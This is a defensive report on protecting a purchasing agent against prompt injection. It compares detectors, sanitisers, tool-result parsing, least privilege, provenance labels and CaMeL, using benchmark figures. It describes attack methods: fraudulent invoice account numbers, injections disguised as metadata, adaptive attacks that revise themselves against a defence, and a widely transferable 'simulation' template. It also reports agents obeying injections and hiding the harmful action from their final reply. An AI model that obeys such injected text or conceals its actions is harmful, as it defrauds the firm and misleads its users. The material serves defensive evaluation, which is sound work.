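The response to an alarm should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Dropping a web page does little harm if the agent can find the same facts elsewhere. Dropping an invoice blocks the task, so a person should review the invoice. Cleaning the text lets the task continue, but the cleaner may remove a genuine line or leave part of the attack in place. Stopping the task is best when nobody can undo the next action.

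### Every inspection adds false alarms

At a 1% false-positive rate, 20 independent inspections would flag 18% of harmless tasks at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). At 0.1%, they would flag 2%. But reaching the lower rate requires a stricter threshold, which misses more attacks, so adding inspection points can lower coverage.

If the team accepts false alarms on 2% of harmless tasks, it can run two inspections per task at a 1% false positive rate or 20 at 0.1%. Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 94.8% of attacks at the 1% rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. If 80% of attacks pass through one of the two busiest points, inspecting only those points catches about 76% of all attacks. Inspecting all 20 points catches about 65% if each attack passes through only one. Attacks that pass through several points would narrow the gap, because the detector would have more chances to catch them.

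The false-alarm calculation assumes independent errors, an assumption we can test with Liu's results. The 97 AgentDojo tasks produced 339 harmless outputs, or about 3.5 per task. A detector that independently flagged a share *f* of these outputs would block about 1 − (1 − *f*)^3.5 of the tasks.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked: predicted | Tasks blocked: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
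| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |

The prediction was too high for five of the six detectors, partly because false alarms cluster. If a tool's standard reply sets off the detector, a task that calls the tool three times produces three alarms but is blocked only once. Tasks also differ in length, which lowers the true figure even when errors are independent.

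False positives don't always cluster in the same tasks. ProtectAI v1's rates correspond to 12 flagged outputs in 12 different tasks. For planning, the safe upper limit on a task's chance of at least one false positive is therefore the number of inspections multiplied by the FPR, or 20% for 20 inspections at 1%.

### When a second detector helps

Overlap is helpful for false alarms but harmful for misses. If two detectors each miss 30% of attacks, they jointly miss 9% when their errors are independent and 30% when they miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses:

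joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each detector misses 30% of attacks, this comes to 9% plus 21% times *ρ*. The formula applies when both detectors read the same input. If one component cleans the text before the next one reads it, the team has to test the whole sequence.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a study of jailbreak defences that found correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of defences it could measure. Correlations in that range would give a joint miss rate between 15% and 25% in the example. Almost all of the correlation between different kinds of defence disappeared when the study compared attacks of similar difficulty, which suggests they failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them. The study covered only single-message jailbreaks, so the correlations may differ for injections in an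 agent system.

Detectors of injections do make partly different errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Send a SCOUT First*, tested ten detectors and judges on 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs. Four of them show the pattern:

| Detector | Hidden attacks missed | Tool attacks missed | Data-theft attacks missed | Direct attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 36.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 32.8% |
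| PIGuard | 9.6% | 11.9% | 14.6% | 0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.1 as a judge | 18.5% | 23.8% | 14.6% | 0% | 7.2% |

The DeBERTa classifier caught every tool attack, including the nine that GPT-4o missed. If the team flagged an input whenever either detector raised an alarm, it would catch at least nine more attacks than with GPT-4o alone, but false alarms would rise from four to at least 64. *WAInjectBench* (2025) notes the same trade-off in detectors for web agents. It also tests majority voting, which reduces false alarms but catches fewer attacks.

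Zhang and colleagues' system, SCOUT, is designed to combine detectors without running all of them on every input. For each input, it looks up similar past examples, predicts which lightweight detectors will be right, and takes a weighted vote among them. If the vote is close, it can send the input to GPT-4o. At the paper's main setting, SCOUT missed 16 attacks, compared with GPT-4o's 30, and took 40% less time. But it also flagged 14 harmless inputs, compared with GPT-4o's four. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 1% of SCOUT's alarms would be real, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's. Because SCOUT raised more false alarms, the test doesn't show that it detects attacks better than GPT-4o at the same false positive rate.

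To test whether any second detector helps, the team should set the pair and the original detector alone to the same false positive rate (FPR), then compare how many attacks each setup catches. A second detector is more likely to help if it uses different information from the first. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that checking whether an action fits the user's request helped most when thresholds kept the FPR low.

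Combining defences can also break them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four memory defences wrapped around one another. The wrapping cut off one component's access to the memory store, and that component failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed. A component that failed silently might have looked as if it had found nothing suspicious. After each change, the purchasing team should send a known, harmless test attack through every inspection point and check that the alarm arrives.

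### Tool-result gates and parsing

A tool-result gate is a single component between a tool and the agent that both detects injections and responds to them. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, the gate intercepts the tool's raw output, runs several detectors on it, and classifies anything suspicious by attack family. It then blocks the output, passes it on with a warning, or marks it as quoted data. The team can choose a different response for each tool or attack family. The gate also stays in place if the firm changes the agent's model.

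The accuracy of its detectors limits how well a gate can work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* tested its own detectors, with the trained classifier switched off, on 50 generated business documents. They caught 22 of 30 injections and flagged two of 20 harmless documents. They caught all 18 attempts to steal data, change the assistant's role or misuse a tool, but only four of the 12 attempts to override instructions or extract the system prompt, which read more like an operator's ordinary requests.

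Parsing replaces the verdict with a selection. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, use the fact that tools often return more than an agent needs. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the tool runs, a model states what data it expects, in what format and within what limits.
2. The tool returns its output.
3. The model extracts only the expected data, and the agent receives those fields and nothing else.

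If the agent needs an email address, an instruction in the contact's "comments" field never reaches it. Some tasks, such as summarising an email, need the whole text. For these, a second module gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module can reject the text or have the model remove the words that triggered the call.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with the strongest of three fixed attacks. "Tasks" is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there is no attack.

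| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: tasks | ASR | Llama-3.1-70B: tasks | ASR | Qwen3-32B: tasks | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 49.5% | 22.2% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% | 34.0% | 5.3% | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| Withholding unneeded tools | 65.0% | 5.7% | 44.3% | 5.6% | 72.2% | 7.9% |
| Parsing and tool-call check | 48.5% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

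Parsing with the tool-call check stopped almost every attack, but Qwen3-32B then completed little more than half as many tasks as before. Much of that loss came from the second module. With parsing alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9%. (The average ASRs that Yu and colleagues highlight are lower for most defences, partly because they include weaker attacks and count the attack-free runs as 0%.)

Yu and colleagues say their defence doesn't stop an attacker who changes a value instead of adding an action. In their example, the user wants to pay a doctor, and the tool output gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The fraudulent invoice works the same way. The payments agent needs an account number, and the false one has the right format, so the parser would pass it on.

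### Do simple filters look too good?

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argue for simple filters, which they call firewalls. Their Sanitizer is a language model that receives the user's request and a tool's output and rewrites the output to remove any suspected injection. Their Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool. Neither needs training. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o.

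| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Withholding unneeded tools | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both firewalls | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer did better alone than with the Minimizer, which removed information that some tasks needed. The Sanitizer also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero or near zero on two other benchmarks. On a fourth, Agent Security Bench, the ASR fell from about 69% to 16%.

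Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat the success partly as evidence that the benchmarks are flawed. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite content that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't finish even if it ignores the attack. Some of the scoring is also too strict. One task fails if the recipient gets two messages, even when one of them is correct. Correcting such problems raised the share of tasks that an undefended GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen it. Without this step, the attack success rate against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

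The attacks were also weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a stronger three-stage test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when an attack failed. The first stage used AgentDojo's own attacks. The second disguised the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy. In the third, a language model with information about the defence used feedback to revise the attack up to ten times.

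| Defence | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

In the second stage, 12.5% of attacks succeeded against the Sanitizer without being adapted to it, although the paper's discussion describes the attack success rate as non-trivial only in the third stage. A purchasing team that read only the main results would expect no attacks to succeed, but a determined attacker might succeed almost a third of the time.

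A sanitiser is still worth trying on the web tool, where it stops common attacks with low overhead and a rewritten sentence does little harm. On invoices, though, the sanitiser could change a digit when it rewrites a record, so the payment check should take the account number and amount from the original document.

### Controls that don't have to recognise an attack

**Least privilege** means giving each agent only the tools and data that its job requires. The mailbox agent can read email but can't pay anyone. The web-research agent can't open the inbox. The payments agent can pay only confirmed accounts, up to a set amount. If the web-research agent reads an injected request for a transfer, it has no tool to make one.

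In the withheld-tools rows of the two AgentDojo comparisons, a model chose the necessary tools before each task started, and the ASR fell to between 5.6% and 7.9% on all four models. The change in the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from a gain of three percentage points to a loss of 11. Sakib and colleagues found a much larger loss with the same kind of defence on their banking tasks, so the team has to test its own selection of tools. Withholding tools can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, as the fraudulent invoice does.

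**Provenance labels** follow data through the system. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites FIDES, a Microsoft Research system that attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to what a model and its tools receive. In the purchasing assistant, text from an outside email would get a low-integrity label. A summary based on that email would inherit the label, and so would an account number copied from the summary. The payment tool could refuse any low-integrity account number, even if the request came from the orchestrator. Message signing wouldn't show that the account number came from an outside email, because a signature identifies only the sender.

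Low-integrity labels spread to nearly all of the orchestrator's information about an invoice, including the amount, because that information comes from outside the firm. Refusing all low-integrity values would block every payment. The team needs a separate rule for each field, such as taking the account from the confirmed supplier record and accepting the invoice's amount only if it matches the order.

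**Separating planning from untrusted data** goes further. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known example. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, systems of this type use a privileged model that deals with the trusted user and a quarantined model, with restricted actions, that reads untrusted sources. CaMeL adds a custom Python interpreter that enforces rules written for each domain. Applied to the invoice, such a design would work like this:

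1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a plan: find the invoice, compare it with the order, pay the supplier.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the payee, amount and account.
3. The interpreter carries out the plan and checks each tool call against the rules.

If the invoice contains a command to forward the supplier list, the command can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. But the false account number still passes through the plan as data, so the payment goes to the attacker unless a rule restricts which accounts the tool may pay.

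On AgentDojo, CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% and completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks, while the Sanitizer completed 74.1%. The comparison is rough, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used its published figures. In their timing test on the banking and Slack tasks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds and the firewall took 3,348. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and someone has to write and maintain its rules. Unlike the Sanitizer's protection, CaMeL's doesn't depend on the attack's wording, but the extra work is easier to justify for a payments agent than for one that summarises web pages.

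None of these controls stops false content that changes an answer without triggering an action. If a supplier's website leads the web-research agent to omit a fraud conviction, the agent has still followed its plan and used only permitted tools. The employee can see from a provenance label that the report relies on the supplier's own site, but not that the report is wrong. For a new supplier, the plan should require a source that the supplier doesn't control, such as a court register, and the report should show which source supports each statement.

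### How often models follow injections

The harm from a missed injection also depends on whether the agent follows it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final response. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

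These rates understate the risk to payments, because a fraudulent transfer costs the firm money even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published attack success rate. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

A low average success rate per attempt can also hide scenarios where attacks succeed more often. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 (35%) did, so the successes were concentrated in particular scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37. The purchasing team should therefore test its own tasks repeatedly instead of relying on a model's average.

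Unlike a stranger sending an invoice, the attackers saw the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew which action to aim for, and could try again after each failure. But each attack had only one turn to succeed. Most of the models ran with reasoning mode off, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Employees of several developers whose models were tested helped design the scenarios.

Some attacks worked widely with very little change. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A set of 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injections isn't enough and that developers should also isolate untrusted input and restrict what agents can do.

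When a developer publishes its own rates, the team should check which safeguards were active. A rate measured with the developer's detectors switched on doesn't apply to a firm that uses the model without them.

The team can estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the detector's miss rate by the rate at which the agent obeys injected instructions, provided that missed attacks succeed about as often as caught ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) supports this assumption for two production detectors. Between 39% and 44% of the attacks they missed succeeded, compared with 37% to 46% of those they caught. An attacker who adapts to both the detector and the agent could do better.

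Even if the detector misses an injection and the agent obeys it, the payment check would stop a transfer to an unconfirmed account, but it would not stop an injection that makes the web-research agent recommend a dishonest supplier. To measure that risk, the team can plant the injection on a copy of the supplier's website and compare the agent's reports with and without it.
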